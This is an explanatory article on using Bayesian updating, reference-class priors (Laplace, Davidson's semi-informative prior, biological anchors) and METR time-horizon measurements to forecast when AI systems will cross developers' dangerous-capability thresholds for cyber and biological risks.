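# Bayesian Updating and Expert Estimates in Forecasts of Dangerous AI Capabilities

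## What is being forecast, and what does Bayesian updating add?

Bayesian updating is a method of revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It starts with a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability of that claim given the evidence. Doctors use it to interpret test results, and engineers use it to estimate how often rare equipment failures will happen. Researchers have also proposed using it to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become able to do dangerous things, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks without a person directing each step. Nobody has a long record of such events to count, so many of the numbers have to come from experts.

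The companies that build the most advanced AI models have practical reasons to want these estimates. Several have published safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards once their models reach stated levels of ability. Anthropic calls these conditional or "if-then" commitments. Meeting them takes preparation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that it was revised partly because safeguards for stronger models will need more planning and coordination across the company. A developer that learns its model has reached one of these levels only when the test results come in may have to stop work, or continue without the required safeguards, while it builds them.

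### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many hardened critical systems. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, while for a Critical model it also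 requires them during development and halts further development until it has specified what they should be. OpenAI was rewriting the framework that sets these levels in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but the two levels were still in use that November, when CNA published *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

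Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. *CB Threat Models* reproduces its wording, under which a model meets the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and its earlier text concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that since May 2026 a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. It adds that Anthropic regards this as a clarification, though Anthropic's version history (2026) lists it as a revision of the threshold. For a forecaster, the date of the change matters more than what it is called, because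 a probability given for CB-2 in April 2026 and one given in June may not be about the same claim. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years.

Google DeepMind's definition instead depends on expected harm. Under version 3.0 of its framework, a model reaches the first cyber level when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale (reproduced in Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's performance at a task. To decide whether a model has reached this level, an assessor has to know something about attackers and defenders as well as about the model.

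That brings the definition close to a risk threshold, which is a level of expected harm, rather than of ability, that someone judges unacceptable. Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI. It treats capabilities as sources of risk, and a capability score as an input to a risk model that estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at writing exploits, and both models are over the same capability threshold. One company sells access to anyone with a credit card, while the other admits forty vetted security firms and monitors what they do. The expected harm from the first model could easily be many times greater, so a regulator with a risk threshold might refuse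 it and accept the second.

The frameworks contain parts of a risk threshold. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This definition sets a level of severity, but not the probability at which the company would consider the risk of such a harm too high.

A forecast also needs a claim that somebody can later mark true or false, and many published thresholds are weak in this respect. Jackson and colleagues object to undefined qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "significant", missing baselines for comparison, and uncertainty over whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. Two people could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether its help is significant. A few companies have tried numerical thresholds. Magic, an AI developer, includes in its threshold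 a tenfold cut in what it costs a malicious expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed the figure. More recently, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers share thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easier to score than "significant help" but less closely connected to any particular danger, so a forecaster who uses it may get a clear question that matters less.

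Jackson and colleagues also object that developers treat thresholds as strict yes-or-no points, while risk management in other fields uses probabilities. This seems to confuse a sharp threshold with certainty about whether a model has crossed it. Developers can set a sharp threshold and still assign a probability to a model having crossed it, and the sharpness makes that probability easier to state. The mistake would be to treat one test result as conclusive.

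### Whether a system has crossed, and when one will

Whether a model is over the threshold is a question about the present, and it has an answer even if nobody knows it. Developers try to answer it with tests, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the usual ones. A developer may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. It may test for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that specialists regard as the bottleneck to an attack. It may also ask novices to work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference. The answer can stay uncertain after much testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path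 to Astra* (2026) placed the model over the Critical threshold.

When the first system will cross a capability threshold depends on every developer's models, including ones that nobody has yet planned. A forecast of that date is more informative as a probability distribution than as a single date. The distribution divides 100% probability among the possible times of the first crossing and the possibility that it never happens. The invented example below shows how a forecaster might state one at the end of 2026 for a threshold that no system has yet reached.

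| First crossing | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 25% | 40% |
| 2029 | 20% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| Later, or never | 30% | |

The probability of a crossing by a fixed date is the sum of the probabilities for all periods up to that date. By the end of 2028 it is 15% plus 25%, or 40%. If T is the date of the first crossing, the right-hand column gives P(T ≤ t) for each year-end t, which can never fall as t moves later. The median, the point at which this total passes 50%, lies in 2029. Another forecaster could have the same median but put 2% on 2027 instead of 15%. The median does not show that difference, which would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to build safeguards this year.

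The distribution changes even if no crossing occurs. Suppose 2027 ends without one, and that people would have noticed if it had happened. The forecaster then removes the 15% assigned to 2027 and scales the remaining 85% up to 100%. The chance of a crossing by the end of 2028 falls from 40% to 25/85, or 29%, while the chance of a crossing within 2028 rises from 25% to the same 29%.

The answers to the two questions depend on each other. Suppose only one developer is near the threshold, and it plans two releases before some deadline. Its next model has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, and if that model doesn't cross, the one after has a 30% chance. The probability of a crossing by the second release is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. A forecaster who revises the 20% after testing the next model must also revise the date forecast.

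### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic of revision is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

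For example, a forecaster might give a prior of 20% to the claim that a developer's next model is over a threshold. If 90% of models over the threshold pass a test, along with 30% of models that are not over it, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. The prior odds of 1 to 4 then become 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or 43%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, so the odds become 1 to 28, a probability of 3.4%.

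A pass raises the probability that a model is over the threshold from 20% to about 43%, which is less than many people expect from a test this good. Of 100 such models, 20 are over the threshold, and 18 of those pass. The other 80 are not over it, but 24 of them also pass. That makes 42 passes, of which only 18 come from dangerous models. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are four times as many models that can produce them.

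Bayes' rule requires people to state how strong the evidence from a result is, preferably before they see it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this strength varies considerably between evaluations, with quick automated benchmarks providing weaker evidence and studies with human participants providing stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio measures this strength. If 90% of models over the threshold pass a benchmark and so do 85% of the others, a pass has a ratio of about 1.06. It would raise a 20% probability that a model is over the threshold to only 21%, so the developer has gained almost no evidence about the threshold, even if the score looks impressive.

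Before the test, the developer can also work out how likely each result is. The chance of a pass is 42% (18% from models over the threshold plus 24% from the rest), and the chance of a failure is 58%. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by these chances, is 0.42 × 43% + 0.58 × 3.4% = 20%, which is the same as the prior. This property is called conservation of expected evidence. It holds for every test because each model over the threshold either passes or fails, and sorting the models by result doesn't change how many are over the threshold.

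The property implies that a forecaster who says 20% today, but expects to say about 40% after the next round of tests whatever they show, should already say 40%. It also implies that if a pass would raise the probability, a failure must lower it, so a forecaster who would find a pass alarming can't treat a failure as uninformative.

Testing still tends to move belief towards the truth. In the example, the expected posterior is 39% if the model is over the threshold and 15% if it is not. These two movements cancel out only for someone who does not yet know whether the model is over the threshold.

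### Where experts enter

To estimate the pass rates, a developer would ideally test many models known to be over the threshold, but none exist if no system has reached it. When those test results are unavailable, experts can supply the prior, the likelihoods, or a judgement that somebody else then treats as evidence.

An expert who supplies the prior directly estimates the probability that the next model is over the threshold. Jackson and colleagues want such estimates for their Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and their dependencies, with probabilities that can be updated when any variable is observed. They would weight each expert's estimate as if it summarised a certain number of past cases, so that real data gradually outweigh it.

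Supplying likelihoods is a more unusual task. The expert has to estimate how often a model over the threshold would pass the test and how often a model that is not over it would pass. Neither estimate should depend on which kind of model the expert thinks is being tested.

In the remaining use, the expert examines the model and says "over" or "not over", and the forecaster treats the answer as another test result. Suppose a specialist says "over" for 80% of models that are over and 20% of models that are not. Her "over" then has a likelihood ratio of 4. After the pass in the example, it would raise the odds from 3:4 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if her errors are unrelated to the test's, and they will be related if she has read the test report first. People find it hard to meet this requirement and several others on expert estimates.

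The type of expert also matters. A domain expert has specialist knowledge of the subject of the question, such as virology or network security, and is the natural person to ask which skills a novice would need to make a weapon. A practitioner builds or tests AI systems for a living and should know more about what the next model is likely to do, and about whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly run test. A superforecaster is a generalist selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments, who may know little about either field but has practice in turning scattered information into probabilities. A virologist's knowledge of laboratory bottlenecks gives her no particular insight into AI companies' release schedules, so her estimate of a date may deserve much less weight than her estimate of a likelihood. Some people belong to more than one group. For example, a security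 researcher who writes a developer's cyber tests is both a domain expert and a practitioner, and works for a company with an interest in the answer.

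## Where does a prior come from for something that has never happened?

Forecasters usually take a prior from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened when they could have. For something that has never happened, the base rate is zero. A prior of zero is useless, because no likelihood ratio can raise it.

Most attempts to set such a prior concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than a single dangerous capability. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition is much broader than the capability thresholds in safety frameworks, but the arithmetic is the same.

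### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest solution comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose someone has seen the sun rise on N days and knows nothing else about it. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance p of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the chance of another one tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before counting. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* recounts that Laplace applied this to 5,000 years of sunrises and calculated odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day.

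To apply the rule to AGI, a forecaster counts the years that have passed without it. Davidson starts in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. By 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

Laplace's rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year. The chance of ten failures in a row would have been 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11, so they should have been 91% confident of having AGI within ten years. Ambitious research almost never goes that fast, and people knew this in 1956. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule also gives a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb. The rule goes wrong because it treats all values of p as equally likely.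 *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues that a chance between 0 and 0.0001 deserves more weight than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, because many processes succeed only in rare cases.

The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first ten years falls from 91% to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence with a formula that gives the same answer whatever the unit of time. After T years without an event, the chance that the next t years will also pass without one is 1/(1 + t/T). For AGI, 64 years of failure and 16 more to come give 1/(1 + 16/64), or an 80% chance of no AGI by 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is still 20%. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their formula is a poor guide when there is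 good reason to expect a long wait.

The prior also depends on when you start counting years without AGI. Under Laplace's rule, a count from 1800 gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, while a count from 2000 gives 43%.

### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Davidson keeps the fixed but unknown chance p and makes four inputs explicit. The start date sets when to begin counting failures, and the trial definition specifies what counts as one. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly the forecaster's estimate moves away from f as failures accumulate.

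Davidson replaces Laplace's flat prior with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(v−1) × (1 − p)^(w−1), where v and w act as numbers of imaginary successes and failures. The average value of p is v/(v + w), which is the first-trial probability f, so v + w = v/f.

Now suppose that n trials fail. Each failure has probability 1 − p, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by (1 − p)^n. The result is another beta distribution, with w + n in place of w. Its average is the chance of success on the next trial:

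P(success on next trial) = v/(v + w + n) = v/(v/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which v = 1 and f = 1/2.

The smaller v is, the more failed trials lower the estimate. If f is 1/100 and 100 trials fail, the chance of success on the next trial drops to 1/1,100 when v is 0.1, to 1/200 when v is 1, and only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson finds the drop to 1/1,100 far too large and the one to 1/110 too small, and prefers a v between 0.5 and 1.

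He takes f from reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases. When v = 1, the chance of success within the first k trials is k/(1/f − 1 + k), so a forecaster can work backwards from a success rate to f. If researchers solved a quarter of comparable problems within 20 years, f would be 1/61 a year. If the forecaster counted in months instead, f would be 1/721 a month and the chance of success within 20 years would still be 25%, so the choice of time unit no longer matters.

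Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually achieved, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that this list leaves out, he conservatively estimates f at 1/300. Mathematicians have solved notable open conjectures at a rate of about 1/170 a year. This is his best data, but solving a conjecture is the least similar of his examples to developing AGI. Inventions that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest that f is below 1/130. He also considers how many major inventions his method would predict if applied to everything researchers are now trying to build, and concludes that f should be below 1/100. He calls all these arguments fairly weak, and settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

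### What 70 years of failure show

With v = 1, f = 1/300 and one trial a year from 1956, 70 trials had failed by the end of 2025, so the chance of success in 2026 is 1/(300 + 70), or 1/370. The chance of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. This product equals 369/379, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of f.

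| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower the estimate of someone who began with Laplace's optimistic prior, but barely change the estimate of someone who began with f = 1/1,000, because that person already expected to wait centuries. Even within Davidson's preferred range of f, the resulting probability varies sixfold, from 0.9% to 5.6%.

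The fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020 is also evidence about which value of f to believe. If f = 1/100, the chance of reaching 2020 without AGI was 99/163, or 61%. If f = 1/1,000, it was 999/1,063, or 94%. The likelihood ratio is 0.61/0.94, or about 0.65, so a forecaster who gave the two values equal weight in 1956 should have lowered the weight on 1/100 to 39% by 2020.

Davidson also reserves some probability for AGI being impossible. Without this, his formula, like Laplace's, makes success certain if people keep trying forever. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes how Haldane, a biologist, changed Laplace's rule for a related reason, so that a claim that something always happens could have a probability above zero. If a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and sets f = 1/300, the absence of AGI by 2020 raises that probability to only 23%. With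 f = 1/10, it would rise to 67%, which Davidson takes as a reason to reject such high values of f.

### Counting research or computing power instead of years

A calendar-year trial treats 1960 and 2020 as equal attempts, although far more people and computers were at work on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore defines a trial instead as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He sets f so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, gets the same forecast as it would with calendar-year trials.

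AI research had been growing at about 11% a year. A year at that rate contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps as a year at 4.3%, so the 64 years to 2020 count as roughly 159 years at the slower rate, and the 16 years to 2036 as roughly 40. With f = 1/300 for a calendar year, the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, up from 4% when each year counted once. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future attempts, but the future attempts matter more when f is this low.

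He also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system, so the forecast depends on future spending. One version of the calculation gives a 7% probability by 2036 if the most expensive training run costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

Davidson's estimates for 2036 show the combined effect of these choices:

| Trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
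|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He averaged over the trial definitions, with some weight on impossibility. This gave central estimates of 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

Quoting the 20% as a forecast for today would be a mistake, because the results date from 2021 and assume a forecaster who deliberately ignores most of the evidence. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. This person knows nothing about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving or what AI researchers expect.

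Davidson meant the figures as a starting point. A forecaster who gets 5% can then ask whether the evidence the model leaves out should raise or lower that estimate. He also used the model to rebut the argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long. He found that past failure alone does not justify a probability much below 5% by 2036. Anyone going lower on that basis must have believed, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

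Later forecasters relied less on the model. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) concluded only that AGI this century was at least plausible. When the forecasting group Samotsvety revised its estimates in January 2023, some members still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors and Laplace's rule, but the group as a whole had moved towards more direct questions, such as how AI might progress year by year and whether a war over Taiwan would interrupt it. Its average forecast was an 81% chance of AGI by 2100, under a definition that required passing a demanding Turing test. Different definitions may explain some of the gap between 20% and 81%, but much of it presumably comes from evidence that Davidson had set aside.

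### Objections to the model

The first trial is hard to take literally, because nobody at Dartmouth could have built AGI by 1957, just as no inventor in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb. Early attempts at an invention often have almost no chance of success, and the chance rises as the prerequisites are met. In Davidson's model, by contrast, the chance is highest at the start and falls with every failure.

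Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic and tests how much it matters. He builds versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. Success in the early years becomes much less likely, but the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The results stay close because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements remain, and there may be only one left.

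This reply works only while the forecaster hasn't examined what remains to be achieved. Suppose the forecaster learns that three independent achievements remain, and applies Laplace's rule to each. Each has a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, and the forecast drops from 20% to 0.8%. Anyone who examines real AI systems will form some view of what remains, and can no longer claim ignorance.

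Later trials also differ from earlier ones because researchers inherit better tools. Counting research or computation accounts for the growth in effort, but it still gives each 1% increase the same chance of success. Davidson replies that his inputs affect the results much more than the shape of the curve does, and that another reasonable curve with similar inputs would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this is inconclusive. His reply seems reasonable for a forecast covering several decades, when the forecaster has no idea which decade matters, but it is much less convincing for a forecast of the next two years.

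But if the inputs drive the results, the forecast is only as good as the choice of f, which rests on a judgement about which past projects resemble AGI. Davidson also concedes this, and says that different people using his method would get different answers. The method at least turns a vague disagreement about dates into a disagreement about f, and a forecaster who can't choose one value can run the calculation with several. Forecasters may also count past failure twice. Anyone who chooses f today knows that AGI did not arrive in the twentieth century and may pick a low value partly for that reason, and the formula then lowers the chance again for the same failure.

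### Priors from an estimated requirement

A forecaster can instead estimate what the technology would require and when developers will have it. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors do this for transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation training it would take. Davidson gives figures for two such comparisons. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in 30 years, and Cotra put the computation in animals' nervous systems over all of evolution at about 10^41 operations. Training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. On these figures, training transformative AI might have required only about three times as much computation as GPT-3, or more than 10^17 times as much.

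If R is the unknown requirement, C(t) is the most computation that anyone will have used by date t, and T is the date of arrival, then:

P(T ≤ t) = P(R ≤ C(t))

In this kind of model, failure can raise the chance of success at the next step, whereas in Davidson's model it always lowers the chance of success on the next trial. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI needs more than 10^20 operations and 90% sure that 10^40 would be enough. Spreading that 90% evenly over the 20 powers of ten in between puts 4.5% on each. If developers work through five of them without success, the chance for the next one rises to 4.5/77.5, or 5.8%, because fewer possibilities remain.

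His model also works poorly with an upper limit. When fitted to the same 90%, it puts more than half of the total probability on the first three powers of ten. Davidson recommends the even spread instead when a forecaster has a credible limit.

Requirement-based priors use more information, but that information can be wrong. The biological anchors assume that computation is the main obstacle, and nobody knows whether the brain or evolution is a good guide to how much computation is needed. Better algorithms also lower the requirement over time. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis in which the computation required for a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell 44-fold in seven years. The forecast date also depends heavily on the method. In a later review, Epoch AI put the median at 2052 for the biological anchors and after 2100 for the semi-informative prior.

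### When the target is only a few model generations away

Davidson's prior is a poor fit for a narrower capability that may be close, such as automating attacks on well-defended networks. He says the method is less useful when people can measure progress towards the goal or recognise clear precursors, and for many dangerous capabilities they can do both.

Each trial should then be a new generation of models, because abilities usually change when a new generation arrives. Counting should begin with the first model that could do a substantial part of the task. Earlier models that could barely write a working program provide almost no evidence about whether the next model can attack a network, so counting them as failures would make the forecast much too low.

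The reference class also has to change, because the history of mathematics is little help here. A forecaster could instead collect cases in which AI systems first managed part of a task and count the generations until one managed all of it. As an invented example, suppose there are 12 such cases, and in five of them a system managed the whole task within two generations. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of (5 + 1)/(12 + 2), or 43%, that the same will happen in the present case. The rule is reasonable here because the two imaginary cases it adds, one success and one failure, have little influence beside 12 real ones. The forecaster still has to decide which cases are similar enough, and must include abilities that stalled, which people are less likely to remember.

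The forecaster needs a release schedule to put a timeframe on that 43% chance. It covers one year if generations arrive every six months and two years if they arrive annually.

The wording of the threshold also matters more. Davidson admits that he might choose the same inputs even if the definition of AGI changed slightly. Over a few model generations, a revision like the one Anthropic made to CB-2 could determine whether the next model crosses the threshold.

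Finally, a forecaster shouldn't treat every failure alike. A model that completes nine of the ten steps of an attack should probably raise the estimated chance that the next generation will succeed. Davidson's formula instead counts it as one failed trial, the same as a model that completes none, and lowers the chance by the same amount in both cases.

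## How does a new capability measurement change the forecast?

If people can measure partial progress towards a threshold, a forecaster no longer has to treat every model that falls short as the same kind of failure. A simple forecast then needs the current level of the ability, its growth rate, and the level at which a system crosses the threshold. If the ability keeps doubling at a steady pace, the wait is:

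wait in years = log₂(required level / current level) / doublings per year

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. The forecaster is unsure of all three inputs, but new measurements usually reduce uncertainty about the growth rate much more than about the required level.

### METR's time horizon

Many forecasters measure the level by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has models attempt a large set of tasks that people have also done. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. For each model, METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures:

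P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is three hours. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them in minutes.

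The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Compared with the horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, it would imply a rate of six doublings a year.

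### Updating the growth rate

In this illustrative example, a forecaster starts with a prior of two doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Results from recent models then suggest three a year, with a standard error of 0.5. These rates are close to the real ones in Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year.

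If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule becomes a weighted average. The weight on each number is one divided by the square of its uncertainty, which gives 1/0.8² = 1.56 for the prior and 1/0.5² = 4 for the data:

posterior mean = (1.56 × 2 + 4 × 3) / (1.56 + 4) = 2.7

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1.56 + 4) = 0.42

The data get 72% of the weight because they are more precise than the prior. This weighting comes from applying the odds form of Bayes' rule to every possible growth rate at once. For example, an estimate of three is 7.4 times as likely if the true rate is three as if it is two.

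Suppose that the best system has a 12-hour horizon and that the threshold is one work-month, or 167 hours. The threshold is then log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings away. The update shortens the median wait from 3.8/2 years, about 23 months, to 3.8/2.7 years, about 17 months. It also raises the chance of a crossing within 18 months from 25% to 67%, so it matters more to a developer deciding whether to build safeguards now than the six-month shift in the median suggests.

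The range of plausible dates also narrows. The forecaster's 80% range for the wait was 15 to 47 months before the data and is 14 to 21 months afterwards. But new data can also widen the range. If data from recent models had indicated one doubling a year, the standard deviation of the growth rate would still have fallen to 0.42, but the 80% range for the wait would have become 25 to 62 months, because small differences in the growth rate change the date more when growth is slow. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, made a similar point when a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty. It expected so on average, but thought that signs of slower progress could leave it less confident.

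These results depend on the standard error being right, and evaluators can easily underestimate it. Suppose an evaluator runs eight tasks ten times each. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 attempts provide only about as much information as 15 independent ones. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis accounts for this correlation by estimating the difficulty of each task, the differences between groups of tasks and the ability of each model together. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES, a statistical framework for AI evaluations, uses this method and is meant for both small and large sets of results. If a better analysis doubled the standard error in the earlier example to 1.0, the posterior growth rate would be 2.4 instead of 2.7.

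### The required level

The 167-hour figure was a guess. If the threshold instead corresponds to a work-year, about 2,000 hours, it is another 3.6 doublings away.

| Doublings a year | Median wait for a work-month | Median wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (before the data) | 23 months | 44 months |
| 2.7 (after the data) | 17 months | 33 months |

With the work-month requirement, the new data moved the forecast by six months. Choosing a work-year instead moves it by 16.

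More METR measurements of the horizon won't show which requirement is correct. A system's horizon doesn't depend on where the threshold is, so any measurement is equally probable under both requirements and has a likelihood ratio of 1. Once the horizon passes 167 hours, people can check directly whether the system has the dangerous ability. If it doesn't, they can rule out the work-month requirement. Until then, a forecaster who gives the two requirements equal weight should keep doing so.

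Evidence about the requirement has to come from other sources, such as real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than METR's trend implies, and that at an 80% success rate the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark the answers. If he is right, a model might need a horizon of several months on METR's tasks before it could do a month of ordinary research. Greenblatt had a related doubt in his 2025 post for Redwood Research, where he thought it unlikely that AI systems would go quickly from 80% reliability on month-long tasks to automating all of AI research.

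The wait also depends on whether each doubling is as hard as the last. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that doublings should get easier. If AI systems eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon has to become infinite, which steady doubling never achieves. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up begins, and past measurements provide little evidence about that. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that a single parameter for this effect could move the AI Futures Project's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

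### When a score is weak evidence

Bayes' rule needs the probability of the observed score at each possible level of ability. Several common problems make this probability hard to state.

When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the test can give only a lower bound on its time horizon. Suppose the best horizon is 12 hours, and a year later an evaluator can say only that it is at least 16. Two doublings a year would put the horizon at 48 hours, and three would put it at 96. Both are well above 16, so the result barely helps distinguish the two rates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much to build and time. If that happened, forecasters couldn't tell steady growth from the start of a rapid acceleration.

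In an update published in November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. New tasks make it harder to compare results over time. Suppose a revised test gives every model a time horizon 25% longer than the old test did. A forecaster who compares a score on the old test with a score on the revised test six months later will overestimate growth by about 0.6 doublings a year. To avoid this, evaluators have to rerun the older models on the new tasks.

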